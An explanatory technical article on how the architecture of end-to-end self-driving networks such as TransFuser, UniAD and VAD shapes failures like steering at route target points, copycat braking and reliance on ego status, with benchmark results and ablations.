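# How network architecture shapes the failures of end-to-end driving models

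## What is an end-to-end driving model, and what counts as a failure of one?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of jointly trained networks, that turns data from a car's cameras and other sensors into a planned path or control commands such as steering and braking. Engineers train the whole system on examples of driving, and it learns from them how the car should respond to sensor data, without hand-written rules for what to do at a junction or behind a parked van.

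Engineers choose the architecture before training. It determines which sensor readings and route information enter the network, where they enter, how the layers connect, and what form the output takes. Training then sets the network's numerical weights. A car may cut a corner because of its architecture, gaps in its training data, or merely an unusual test, and it takes some care to tell which.

End-to-end driving dates back to at least 1989, when a network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32 video image and a laser range finder. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes it as having only 29 hidden units. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places the commercial turning point in 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with a single network.

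### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

TransFuser is a convenient model to walk through because its steps are simple and researchers have kept modifying it. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) built it to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic.

Three cameras face forward, left and right. The software crops their images and joins them into one strip of 704 by 160 pixels. An image encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the strip into coarser and coarser grids of numbers, called features. A second encoder processes data from the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. The software sorts the laser points into a top-down grid that reaches 32 metres ahead and 16 metres to each side, in squares of 12.5 centimetres. The grid also includes the route target point, a coordinate on the planned route that the model should drive towards. The second encoder turns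 this grid into bird's-eye-view features, which represent the surroundings as seen from above.

At several stages the two encoders exchange information through attention, which gives every cell of either grid a weighted mix of the features of all the other cells. The weights depend on what the cells contain. A distant traffic light in the camera image can therefore influence the features of a patch of road in the top-down grid. Models without LiDAR have to build the bird's-eye view from images alone. Many use attention for this too, with each cell of an initially blank top-down grid gathering features from the camera images.

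TransFuser then averages each final grid, compresses each result to 512 numbers and adds the two sets together. The planning decoder, the last part of the network, gets all its information about the scene from the resulting 512 numbers. It reduces them to 64 and passes those to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that produces a sequence one element at a time. The GRU predicts four waypoints, which are future positions of the car at fixed time intervals. At each step, it takes in the latest position and the route target point and outputs the displacement to the next waypoint.

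The steps after that are not learned. Two PID controllers, which are standard feedback formulas like those used in cruise control, convert the waypoints into commands. The direction of the waypoints sets the steering, and the spacing between them sets the throttle and brake. For example, if waypoints half a second apart are 2 metres from each other, the implied speed is 4 metres per second. If all the waypoints are at the car's current position, the car brakes.

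During training, small extra decoders also use the features to predict depth, object classes, a road map and the positions of other vehicles. This helps the features capture useful information, but nothing in the architecture forces the waypoints to agree with the map or vehicle positions that the same network predicts.

### Separate modules, single networks and designs in between

The older way to build a self-driving car is a pipeline of separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, which engineers connect by hand. Each program can be debugged and replaced on its own, but it passes on only what its interface allows. A perception module may output a box and a label such as "car" and drop the rest of the scene. *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a safety problem, because a planner without access to the sensor data cannot recognise or repair perception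 errors.

A single network such as ALVINN has no interfaces between parts, so it produces no intermediate results that an engineer could inspect. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) considers that inadequate for busy city streets and favors the modular end-to-end model, which keeps separate perception, prediction and planning parts but trains them jointly. The parts pass each other learned features instead of bounding boxes, and training can adjust the perception part's weights in response to errors in the final plan. TransFuser falls somewhere between the two designs, because it predicts a map and vehicles from the shared features but does not feed those predictions to the planner.

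UniAD, the model that Hu and colleagues built, is the standard example of the modular kind. It turns images from several cameras into bird's-eye-view features, which feed a chain of modules:

- TrackFormer detects and follows other road users.
- MapFormer marks lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area.
- MotionFormer forecasts several possible paths for each road user.
- OccFormer predicts which grid cells the road users will occupy.

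The modules communicate through queries, which are learned vectors that each represent one object or road element. One query represents the self-driving car. The planner combines this query with a command (turn left, turn right or keep forward), uses attention to draw information from the bird's-eye-view features, and decodes the result into waypoints. During inference only, a numerical optimiser then moves the waypoints away from cells that OccFormer predicts will be occupied, while keeping them close to the original plan.

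VAD drops UniAD's dense occupancy grids and describes the scene in vectors. Lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings become lines of points, and other road users' futures become short predicted paths. A query for the car gathers information from the road users and then from the map. A small planning network combines the result with the command and, optionally, the ego status, which is the car's own measured speed, acceleration and turning rate, to produce a path. Jiang and colleagues added three penalties, for coming too close to another road user, coming too close to the road boundary and pointing away from the lane's direction. The two distance penalties are zero beyond a set distance and grow steadily as the car gets closer than that. All three penalties apply only in training, which helps VAD's base version run at 4.5 frames per second against 1.8 for UniAD. However, VAD has no later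 step like UniAD's optimiser, which checks the finished path against the predicted traffic.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) introduced TransFuser++ (TF++), a revision of TransFuser. TF++ keeps the fused camera and LiDAR encoders but replaces the averaging step with a transformer decoder, which uses attention to read the bird's-eye-view grid cell by cell. It outputs a path and a separate target speed instead of waypoints, and a small GRU still refines the path. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) calls the same model TFv5 and introduces a successor, TFv6.

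### Imitation learning and how small errors grow

All these models learn mainly by imitating the recorded actions of a human or an expert program. TransFuser learned from a hand-written program that reads exact positions and speeds from the simulator. The program drove the training routes and produced 228,000 frames, saved at two per second. Training adjusts the model's weights so that its predicted waypoints lie as close as possible to where the program drove. Carmakers record human drivers instead. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for safe outcomes rather than for resembling a driver.

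Copying an expert driver has a weakness regardless of the network's architecture. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that the model learns the expert's responses to situations that the expert caused. Suppose the model steers slightly wide. The next frame shows the lane from an angle that hardly occurs in the recordings, so the next output is less reliable, and the car may drift further. A difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called distribution shift, and in this case the model's own driving creates it.

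Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let a drive have T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as it gets). Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. The model's expected total cost then satisfies

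cost of model ≤ cost of expert + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the car never gets back on track and incurs the full loss at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying that loss by the probability and summing over all t gives an expected total below T²ε.

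If T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the model makes one mistake in ten thousand steps, and the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.0001 = 1. The informal sum comes to about 0.5, because about one drive in a hundred contains a mistake and that drive loses about 50 steps on average. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be Tε, or 0.01. With a drive ten times as long, the bound rises to 100, while Tε rises only to 0.1.

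Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to bring the cost down to the linear figure. The model drives, the expert labels each situation with the correct action, and the engineer adds these labels to the data, retrains the model and repeats. If ε now measures the error in the situations that the model itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over again right after it.

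The bound depends on u. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and with u = 1 the example gives 0.01. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 1. An expert can correct a drift towards the edge of the lane in a second or two but cannot undo a collision. The guarantee for DAgger itself also includes an added constant and assumes a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks do not have. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, the leading CARLA models of 2023 all trained on fixed recordings, the setting in which the quadratic bound applies.

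### Failure modes, hazards and test scores

A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong, such as cutting a turn or not stopping for a blocked road. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm in unfavourable conditions, such as being too close to another road user. One failure mode can produce several hazards, or none if the street is quiet. Safety standards mostly address hazards.

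In TransFuser's training recordings, a car that stands still in one frame very probably stands still in the next. A model that learns this pattern from the data may stop in a queue and never start again, which researchers call the inertia problem. Chitta and colleagues worked around it outside the network by having the controller make the car creep forward for 1.5 seconds after 55 seconds without movement. To avoid hitting the car ahead, they also cancel the creep if the LiDAR registers anything in a small rectangle in front of the car.

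Open-loop testing gives a model frames recorded during a human drive and measures how far its planned path lies from the human's. The frames often come from nuScenes, a public dataset of real traffic. VAD's average distance was 0.72 metres and UniAD's was 1.03. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, count the method's real and varied scenes as an advantage. But each new frame comes from the human's drive whatever the model planned, so the test cannot show errors compounding. A model can also do well by extrapolating from the car's own speed. This is an example of shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in training but does not cause it.

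Closed-loop testing lets the model drive and face the results of its actions. Researchers mostly do this in a simulator, with simulated images and traffic, and the benchmarks have their own flaws. The usual measure is CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions, averaged over routes. In the version that Chitta and colleagues use, each collision multiplies the score by 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a fixed object, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.70. A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8.

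This formula can reward stopping early. A car that drives 60% of a route without an infraction and then stops scores 60, while one that finishes the route but collides with two vehicles scores 36. CARLA has since switched its public leaderboard to a linear penalty because teams had begun to look for the best moment to stop.

The success rate is a stricter measure, the share of routes that the model finishes in the allotted time without any infraction. A model that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60 and a success rate of zero. Many recent papers report both measures on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two scoring protocols in use there, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. One protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction,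 while the other reports speed separately and gives the same model a higher score.

### Telling architecture apart from data

A ranking of models is weak evidence of why one drives better than another. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured driving scores of 83.3 for TransFuser++ and 47.5 for UniAD on familiar kinds of CARLA routes. The two differ in architecture, but TransFuser++ also has LiDAR and used weights from its developers. The UniAD version was a reimplementation that other researchers had trained on Bench2Drive's data. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

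A controlled ablation gives the most direct evidence that architecture affects a failure. It changes one part of the network and holds the data, the training procedure and the test fixed. If the failure becomes rarer, the changed part affects how often it occurs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a change to the data and then a change to the architecture on the same model, TFv5. They first changed only the training data, by rewriting the expert program so that it braked more cautiously and no longer reacted to things not visible to the car's cameras. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. They then kept the new data and removed the GRU from the planning decoder, and the score rose to 40.7. The data change therefore helped more than the decoder change on long routes, but it helped less on Bench2Drive's short routes, where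 the data added 1.4 points and the decoder 2.3.

Even this ablation does not isolate the effect of the GRU. Removing the GRU also removed the route target point's path into the network, so Nguyen and colleagues fed the point to the decoder alongside the bird's-eye-view features. The experiment therefore tests the effect of changing how route information reaches the planned path.

Chance also plays a part, because two copies of one architecture trained on the same data from different random starting weights can drive quite differently. Jaeger and colleagues' reproduction of TransFuser averaged a driving score of 39 with a standard deviation of 9 across three training runs, so a gap of five points between two single runs would mean very little. Nguyen and colleagues also trained each version three times. On the long routes, the standard deviation was 1.5 points with the GRU and 2.9 without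 it, so a gain of more than six points is hard to attribute to chance, although three runs is not many.

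## Why do some models steer at the next route point instead of following the road?

Camera images cannot show whether a car should turn left or go straight at a junction, so an end-to-end driving model also needs route information. Engineers usually supply it as a route target point or as a navigation command, a label such as "turn right at the next intersection" or "follow the lane". The point contains much more geometric information than the command. Jaeger and colleagues found in 2023 that, as a side effect, many of the leading CARLA models plan a path straight at the next target point when the car has drifted off course, even where the road bends away from that line.

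### How the shortcut arises

CARLA's target points lie in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The expert program also keeps to the middle of the lane, so its recorded path passes through every target point. A network can therefore learn to closely match this path either by finding the lane in the sensor data and following it, or by drawing a line to the next target point. On a straight road, both methods give the same path and an equally low training loss.

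Suppose the car has drifted 1 metre to the left on a straight road, and the next target point is 10 metres ahead in the middle of the lane. Steering towards the point, about 6 degrees to the right, brings the car back to the middle. This removes the accumulated steering error and returns the car to a position like those in the training recordings. The same correction happens at every target point. Jaeger and colleagues use this to explain why models of the time completed most of their routes, even though their errors should have compounded because they learned from fixed recordings and drove routes of about 1.5 kilometres.

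If the car is 15 metres before a right-angled corner and the next target point is 15 metres beyond it on the new road, a straight line to the point sets off at 45 degrees and passes more than 10 metres inside the corner. Where traffic drives on the right, following that line in a left turn takes the car through the oncoming lane. Real models do not plan a straight line, but they make similar errors. In night scenes from a town absent from the training data, TransFuser and another CARLA model, TCP, both planned waypoints that tilted towards a target point beyond a turn and led into the opposing lane.

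Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and onto the pavement to test the models far from their training data. TransFuser and TCP planned a path to the nearby target point and drove back to the lane. A version of TransFuser that received commands instead of points got stuck on the pavement.

### Commands compared with target points

To measure how much this behaviour matters, Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of their TransFuser reproduction, one with target points and one with commands. They tested both on 16 routes in two towns excluded from the training data. The table shows the results, along with those of two later changes to the network and its training. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with three test drives per run, and the ± values are standard deviations between training runs. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

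| Route information | Link from encoder to decoder | Shifted training images | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Static collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Averaging | No | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 | – |
| Command | Averaging | Yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 | – |
| Target point | Averaging | No | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 1.04 |
| Target point | Transformer decoder | No | 43 ± 6 | 93 ± 3 | 0.55 |
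| Target point | Transformer decoder | Yes | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 | 0.10 |

Replacing commands with target points raised route completion from 56% to 84%, a difference that chance can't easily explain. Route deviations, which are wrong turns or departures of more than 30 metres from the lane, fell from 0.86 per kilometre to zero. The driving score rose by only 7 points, which is within the spread between training runs. A car that gets further along its route has more opportunities to hit something, and each collision multiplies the score by a factor below one.

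The same pattern was even clearer in AIM, a simpler model without LiDAR. Target points kept the car on its route, raising route completion from 50 ± 3 with commands to 86 ± 8. But they did not improve its driving score, the benchmark's main measure, which was 27 ± 2 with commands and 26 ± 2 with points. Jaeger and colleagues take the AIM result as a sign that the effect does not depend on the architecture. However, AIM and TransFuser share the same GRU planning decoder, so the result rules out LiDAR and sensor fusion as the cause but not the decoder.

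An older way to teach recovery is to train the model on images from off-course positions. Jaeger and colleagues mounted a second camera on the expert's car and moved it at random, by up to 1 metre sideways and 5 degrees of rotation. Half of the training examples used the displaced image, together with the lane-centre path as seen from that position. This is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training examples to add variety. The augmentation made no difference to route completion for the model with commands. The displaced images cover only errors of up to a metre, so a car that drifts further still produces views unlike those in the training data.

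*SimLingo* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which is a driving model built on a pretrained vision and language model. On Bench2Drive, it had a driving score of 85.07 ± 0.95 with target points and 86.08 ± 1.76 with instructions such as "turn right" instead. The paper concludes that recovery through target points is not needed in its setting. That may well be true there, but Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, which gives a car little time to drift. The routes on which Jaeger and colleagues found the large gap were about ten times as long.

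### Why averaging a feature grid discards location

To avoid cutting a corner, a model needs information about where the road goes, and TransFuser's encoder does extract it. Jaeger and colleagues examined a scene where the planned waypoints left the road. The road map that one of the extra training decoders drew from the bird's-eye-view features was still quite accurate. The error therefore arose somewhere between the features and the waypoints.

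Their suspect was global average pooling, the step in which TransFuser averages each feature grid before planning. The bird's-eye-view grid has 8 by 8 cells, and each cell holds many numbers, one per channel. If f(i, j) is the value of one channel in row i and column j, pooling replaces all 64 values with

g = (1/64) × the sum of f(i, j) over all cells.

Averaging gives the same result however the values are arranged. Suppose a channel is 1 in cells with a road edge and 0 elsewhere, and the edge fills one column of an 8×8 grid. The planning decoder gets an average of 8/64 = 0.125 whether that column is on the far left or the far right.

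Averaging does not have to destroy all information about location, because an encoder could learn one channel for edges on the left and another for edges on the right. But training would have to find such channels, and the model can already reach a low training loss easily by using the target point.

The transformer decoder of TransFuser++ keeps the 64 cells separate and adds a position code to each cell's features. Each waypoint has its own learned query, which takes a mix of the cells weighted by their contents and positions. The query for a waypoint 10 metres ahead can give most of its weight to the cells where the road continues.

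With this change, route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. In this version of CARLA, static objects such as poles stand only outside the lanes, so the drop in collisions means that the car stayed in its lane more reliably. Adding the displaced camera images cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. The driving scores on these routes are too noisy to support much of a conclusion, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points.

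Repeating the experiment on the original Longest6 routes, in towns the models had seen in training, gave clearer results. The transformer decoder, an architectural change, raised the driving score from 40 ± 3 to 57 ± 3, and adding data augmentation raised it to 66 ± 4. Static collisions fell from 0.57 to 0.19 per kilometre with the decoder, and to 0.07 with augmentation as well.

Even so, the target point kept a strong influence. Jaeger and colleagues trained a variant whose transformer decoder could attend to the point directly, and the point received 25% of the attention on average, 16.5 times what it would have received if attention were spread equally across the inputs. But attention weights are only a rough guide to what affects an output. Their final model steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, but the expert did so 93% of the time, so that figure is not evidence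 of a shortcut.

### Route information that enters late

Two years later Nguyen and colleagues took up the problem in LEAD. Their starting model, TFv5, already has the transformer decoder, and the bias was still there. Two failure modes stood out:

- When the target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path fell apart into disjointed pieces.
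- When the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it regardless of the traffic. It did the same when the point was inside an obstacle.

Both failures happened in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic, so poor perception is an unlikely cause. Nguyen and colleagues blame how the route information reaches the plan.

Some models steer at the next route point partly because a single point gives them too little information. A point in the next lane shows that the car has to change lanes before it gets there, but not where the change should start or what comes after it. Heading straight for the point is an easy way to choose a path without that information.

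The target point also enters the network late. In TFv5, the path queries, each a list of 256 numbers, first gather information from the scene through six transformer layers. A GRU with 64 hidden units then refines the path, and the target point sets the GRU's starting state. Only this small final stage combines the point with the scene, and it has little capacity to relate the point to the lanes and the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the GRU ends up reinforcing the stronger signal, which is the point.

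Another drawback of this arrangement is that the GRU handles the path, while a separate query predicts the target speed without using the target point. In the training data the car is always on its route, so steering and speed match anyway. Once the car has left the route, the model may steer hard towards the point at a speed that does not suit the turn.

To fix this, they removed the GRU and fed the point to the transformer decoder alongside the scene features, with its coordinates scaled to between −1 and 1. They then replaced the single point with the previous, current and next points. They also made the model switch to the next point sooner, because a point 2 or 3 metres ahead gives almost no information about the path beyond it. The table shows driving scores from three training runs per version, each evaluated once.

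| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 with the original expert data | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| TFv5 with the revised expert data | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| GRU removed, one target point | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| GRU removed, three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

Most of the gain from removing the GRU came from reducing the first failure mode. Several long routes on which TFv5 had failed to produce a coherent path became drivable. It is less certain that the extra target points helped. They added 1.4 points on the long routes, which is well within the noise. On Bench2Drive they added 2.0 points with standard deviations below half a point, so that gain is probably real, although the earlier switching may account for some of it.

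### How the data effect compares

The largest single gain on the long routes came from the revised expert data, although Nguyen and colleagues collected the same number of frames as before, in the same places. The new expert ignores what the cameras cannot see, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path. It was no better at driving than the old expert, but its demonstrations were easier to copy from what the sensors show.

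Even with the extra target points included, the route changes added fewer points than the better data on the long routes (8.1 against 11.5) but more on Bench2Drive (4.4 against 1.4). The changes came in a fixed order, with the better data first, so the architectural gains are on top of the gains from the data. Removing the GRU from a model trained on the old data might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

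The two steering failures, corner cutting and lane fixation, were also still prominent after the data improved, which is why Nguyen and colleagues turned to the architecture. Average scores hide this because they combine these failures with every other kind of error.

A separate comparison gives little support to the idea that GRUs are bad for planning. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) paired two GRU decoders and a plain linear layer with three output formats, and trained each combination three times. Their planner receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of sensor data. The linear layer had the best average normalised driving score (adjusted for route length), at 19.3 against 16.4 and 15.2 for the GRU decoders. But it was the best for only one of the three formats, and the standard deviation of one combination was 10.5.

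PlanT 2.0 also receives 20 route points, 1 metre apart, at its input. All its decoders can therefore use detailed route information that has already mixed with the scene, whether or not a GRU follows. The GRU mattered less in this model, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that the problem arises because the target point enters late.

Giving the model more target points does not seem to be enough either. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) gave the GRU-based TransFuser++ the next two target points instead of one. Its driving score on 400 short routes was 82, compared with 85 with one point. They report no standard deviation for the two-point version, so the drop may be chance, but there was no sign of a gain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that where route information enters the model matters as well as how much it gets.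 Their evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because they tested three points only in the model without the GRU.

When Nguyen and colleagues weakened the shortcut, each change reduced most types of infraction but increased route deviations, because the model no longer steered back to the target point after leaving the route. The shortcut had compensated for the inability of models trained by imitation to recover from their own errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training in closed loop, with DAgger or reinforcement learning, so that the model practices returning to the route from positions the expert never reaches.

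### When the route information has too little effect

Models that receive commands can fail in the opposite way, by planning much the same path whatever the command is. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this with a version of TransFuser on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses scenes from real recordings and scores a four-second plan out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The model scored 84.0 with the correct commands, 84.4 with no command and 84.7 with random commands. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports a similar result for another model, whose NAVSIM score fell by only 0.2 points without the command, a drop whose 95% interval barely excludes zero.

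Despite these scores, commands can affect the plan. When Hua and colleagues changed the command to "turn right" in one roundabout scene, the model planned a path against the traffic. But in an open junction where the human driver had turned right, the model did not plan to go forward or turn left when given those commands. An average over thousands of scenes, most of them without a choice of direction, can hide both kinds of error.

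Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, looked only at junctions. They gave Hydra-MDP, a model that picks the best-scoring path from a fixed list, commands for directions that the road allowed but the human driver had not taken, and it failed to follow more than 30% of these commands. They trace this partly to the training data, which pairs each scene with a single command. If every picture of a given junction comes with "turn left", a network can learn to turn left from the picture alone. They also trace it to the scores, which barely penalise a safe drive in the wrong direction.

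To fix this, Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 14,918 junction scenes, each paired with every feasible command. Training on it made several models of different architectures follow commands better, so the data seem to be a large part of the cause here. This failure and the target-point shortcut still share a cause. In both cases, the training recordings let a network predict the right path from either the point or the scene alone.

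Route points at a moderate spacing may be a reasonable compromise. Hua and colleagues built a new model and gave it points along the route ahead, with noise added to imitate positioning errors. Its NAVSIM score was 86.1 with commands, 86.4 with two points 20 metres apart, 87.7 with four points 10 metres apart and 87.2 with eight points 5 metres apart. They suggest that closely spaced points make the car follow the line too closely when it has to go around an obstacle. However, the scores for four and eight points differ by just 0.5, and they do not report repeated training runs.

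### When the test itself moves the point

A model can also meet target points in testing that are very different from those in its training data, and its errors then reflect the test as much as the network. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) reports such a mismatch in Bench2Drive. In the training recordings, the target point is a median of 4.94 metres ahead of the car, and 90% of the distances are between 4.06 and 6.60 metres. In the test, the software thins out the route and then picks the next remaining point. The median distance in testing was 64.6 metres for UniAD and 16.6 metres for VAD, and UniAD's target point was behind the car in 13.7% of frames.

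The navigation command comes from the same place on the route as the point, so it also changes at the wrong moment. A car may receive "turn right" too early, start to turn, and then receive "straight" at the junction, a combination that never occurs in training.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues wrote a route planner that keeps route points at distances close to those in training. Before testing it, they stopped the benchmark's controller from doing its own steering toward the target point. UniAD's driving score rose from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3, with no change to either network. UniAD's success rate also rose from zero to 10%, but this was only one more successful route because the test had ten.

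Zimmerlin and colleagues report that target points on CARLA's newer routes can be up to 200 metres apart, which makes a straight line to the next point an even poorer guide to the road. On real streets the points may also be in the wrong place. In CARLA this is less of a problem, because the maps are exact and Jaeger and colleagues used a filter to reduce the average error in the car's simulated satellite position from about 0.7 metres to less than 0.1. A car that corrects its course by driving to the target point copies any error in the point's position, so if an outdated map puts the point a metre to the left of the lane's centre, the car will end up about a metre to the left.

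## Why can a model plan well on a benchmark with its cameras blanked?

Like route information, ego status can stand in for a view of the road. Ego status is the set of measurements of the car's own motion, and many end-to-end driving models receive it. In 2023 Li and colleagues tested VAD with blank camera images on nuScenes, the dataset of recorded traffic. Its planned paths were on average 0.46 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres with working cameras. VAD could still plan because a car mostly keeps doing what it was doing, so its current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds.

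Suppose a car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second and the driver speeds up by 0.2 metres per second every second. A planner that assumes constant speed will be off by 0.1 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after three. If the planner also receives the acceleration, this error disappears. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an average error of 0.83 metres over the whole test set, lower than the 1.03 metres of UniAD without ego status.

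### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

Imitation learning trains a network to predict the expert's action, and a side effect of the action can predict it as well as its cause does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can reach a low training error by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian. If engineers cover the dashboard before training, the network has to learn to detect the pedestrian instead. Causal confusion is this failure, in which a model mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

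A record of the car's recent motion can act like the dashboard light. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a video-game city, where researchers trained the same network with and without the car's past positions. The version with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse. It needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the collision counts varied a lot.

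*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named the most common version the copycat problem. The network learns to repeat the expert's previous action. This can happen when actions change rarely and the inputs reveal the previous one. The network does not need a direct record of past actions, because two successive images can show whether the car was moving.

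Suppose a car is recorded at ten frames per second while it waits 30 seconds at a red light. The expert brakes in 300 frames and then accelerates when the light turns green. A network that copies the previous action is wrong only once, in the frame where the expert pulls away. When the network drives, however, the previous action is its own, so after stopping it keeps braking and the car never moves. This is the inertia problem that TransFuser works around by forcing the car to creep forward. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that in a moving car, the same copying can make the model brake late for a pedestrian or not at all.

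In 2021 Wen, Lin and colleagues, in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gave a rough condition for when training favours copying. Let ε be the share of frames in which the expert's action changes unexpectedly, and suppose that copying has an error of 1 in those frames and 0 in all others. Its average training error is then ε. Training prefers copying if

ε < average training error of the network that would drive best.

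In the traffic-light example, ε is about 1/300, or 0.003. A network that drives well but has an average error of 0.01, perhaps because it brakes slightly more smoothly than the expert, scores worse than the copycat. Wen and colleagues note that the argument is not fully rigorous, but it explains why testing on more recordings from the same expert will not expose the problem. The copycat is right in nearly all of those frames too.

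More data of the same kind may even worsen the problem. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of CARLA driving. The share of drives that ended in inertia failure, meaning the car stood still for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out, grew with the amount of data. As a partial remedy, they added a branch to the network that predicts the car's speed from the image, which pushes the image features to capture cues such as free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) suggests that traffic can help, because the movement of other vehicles can prompt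 a stationary car to set off.

Withholding the speed would be simplest, but a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. In 2021 experiments by Wen and colleagues in dense CARLA traffic, a model given one image and the speed completed 42.7% of its drives, while one given only the image completed 9.2%. Adding six past frames lowered the first model's success rate to 33.0% and raised the second's to 25.7%. So past frames help when they supply missing information, but otherwise they mostly give the network something to copy.

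### Where ego status enters the network

Li and colleagues built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only ego status and a driving command, with no camera input. An earlier network, AD-MLP, had done well on nuScenes with the car's past path as an extra input. Li and colleagues left the past path out of Ego-MLP because a human had driven it and it might reveal the answer.

They also compared versions of UniAD and VAD with ego status in different places. Both models build their bird's-eye-view features with BEVFormer, a module that adds ego status to a blank grid before adding any information from the images. Researchers could therefore leave ego status out of the planner without noticing that the model still had it. Removing it from BEVFormer barely affects object detection but greatly affects planning.

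The table gives averages over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead. Li and colleagues introduced the measure of road-boundary collisions, which is the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

| Model | Ego status in bird's-eye view | Ego status in planner | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-boundary collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
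| UniAD | Yes | No | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | No | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Straight on at current speed | – | – | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | – | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |

Ego-MLP matches the best versions of UniAD and VAD on path error and collisions, and it clearly beats any version without ego status in the planner. In the table, when both larger models have ego status in the bird's-eye view, UniAD's path error is 0.66 metres, slightly better than VAD's 0.72. The usual comparison favours VAD because it sets that often-quoted 0.72 against 1.03 for UniAD, which matches the UniAD version without ego status there.

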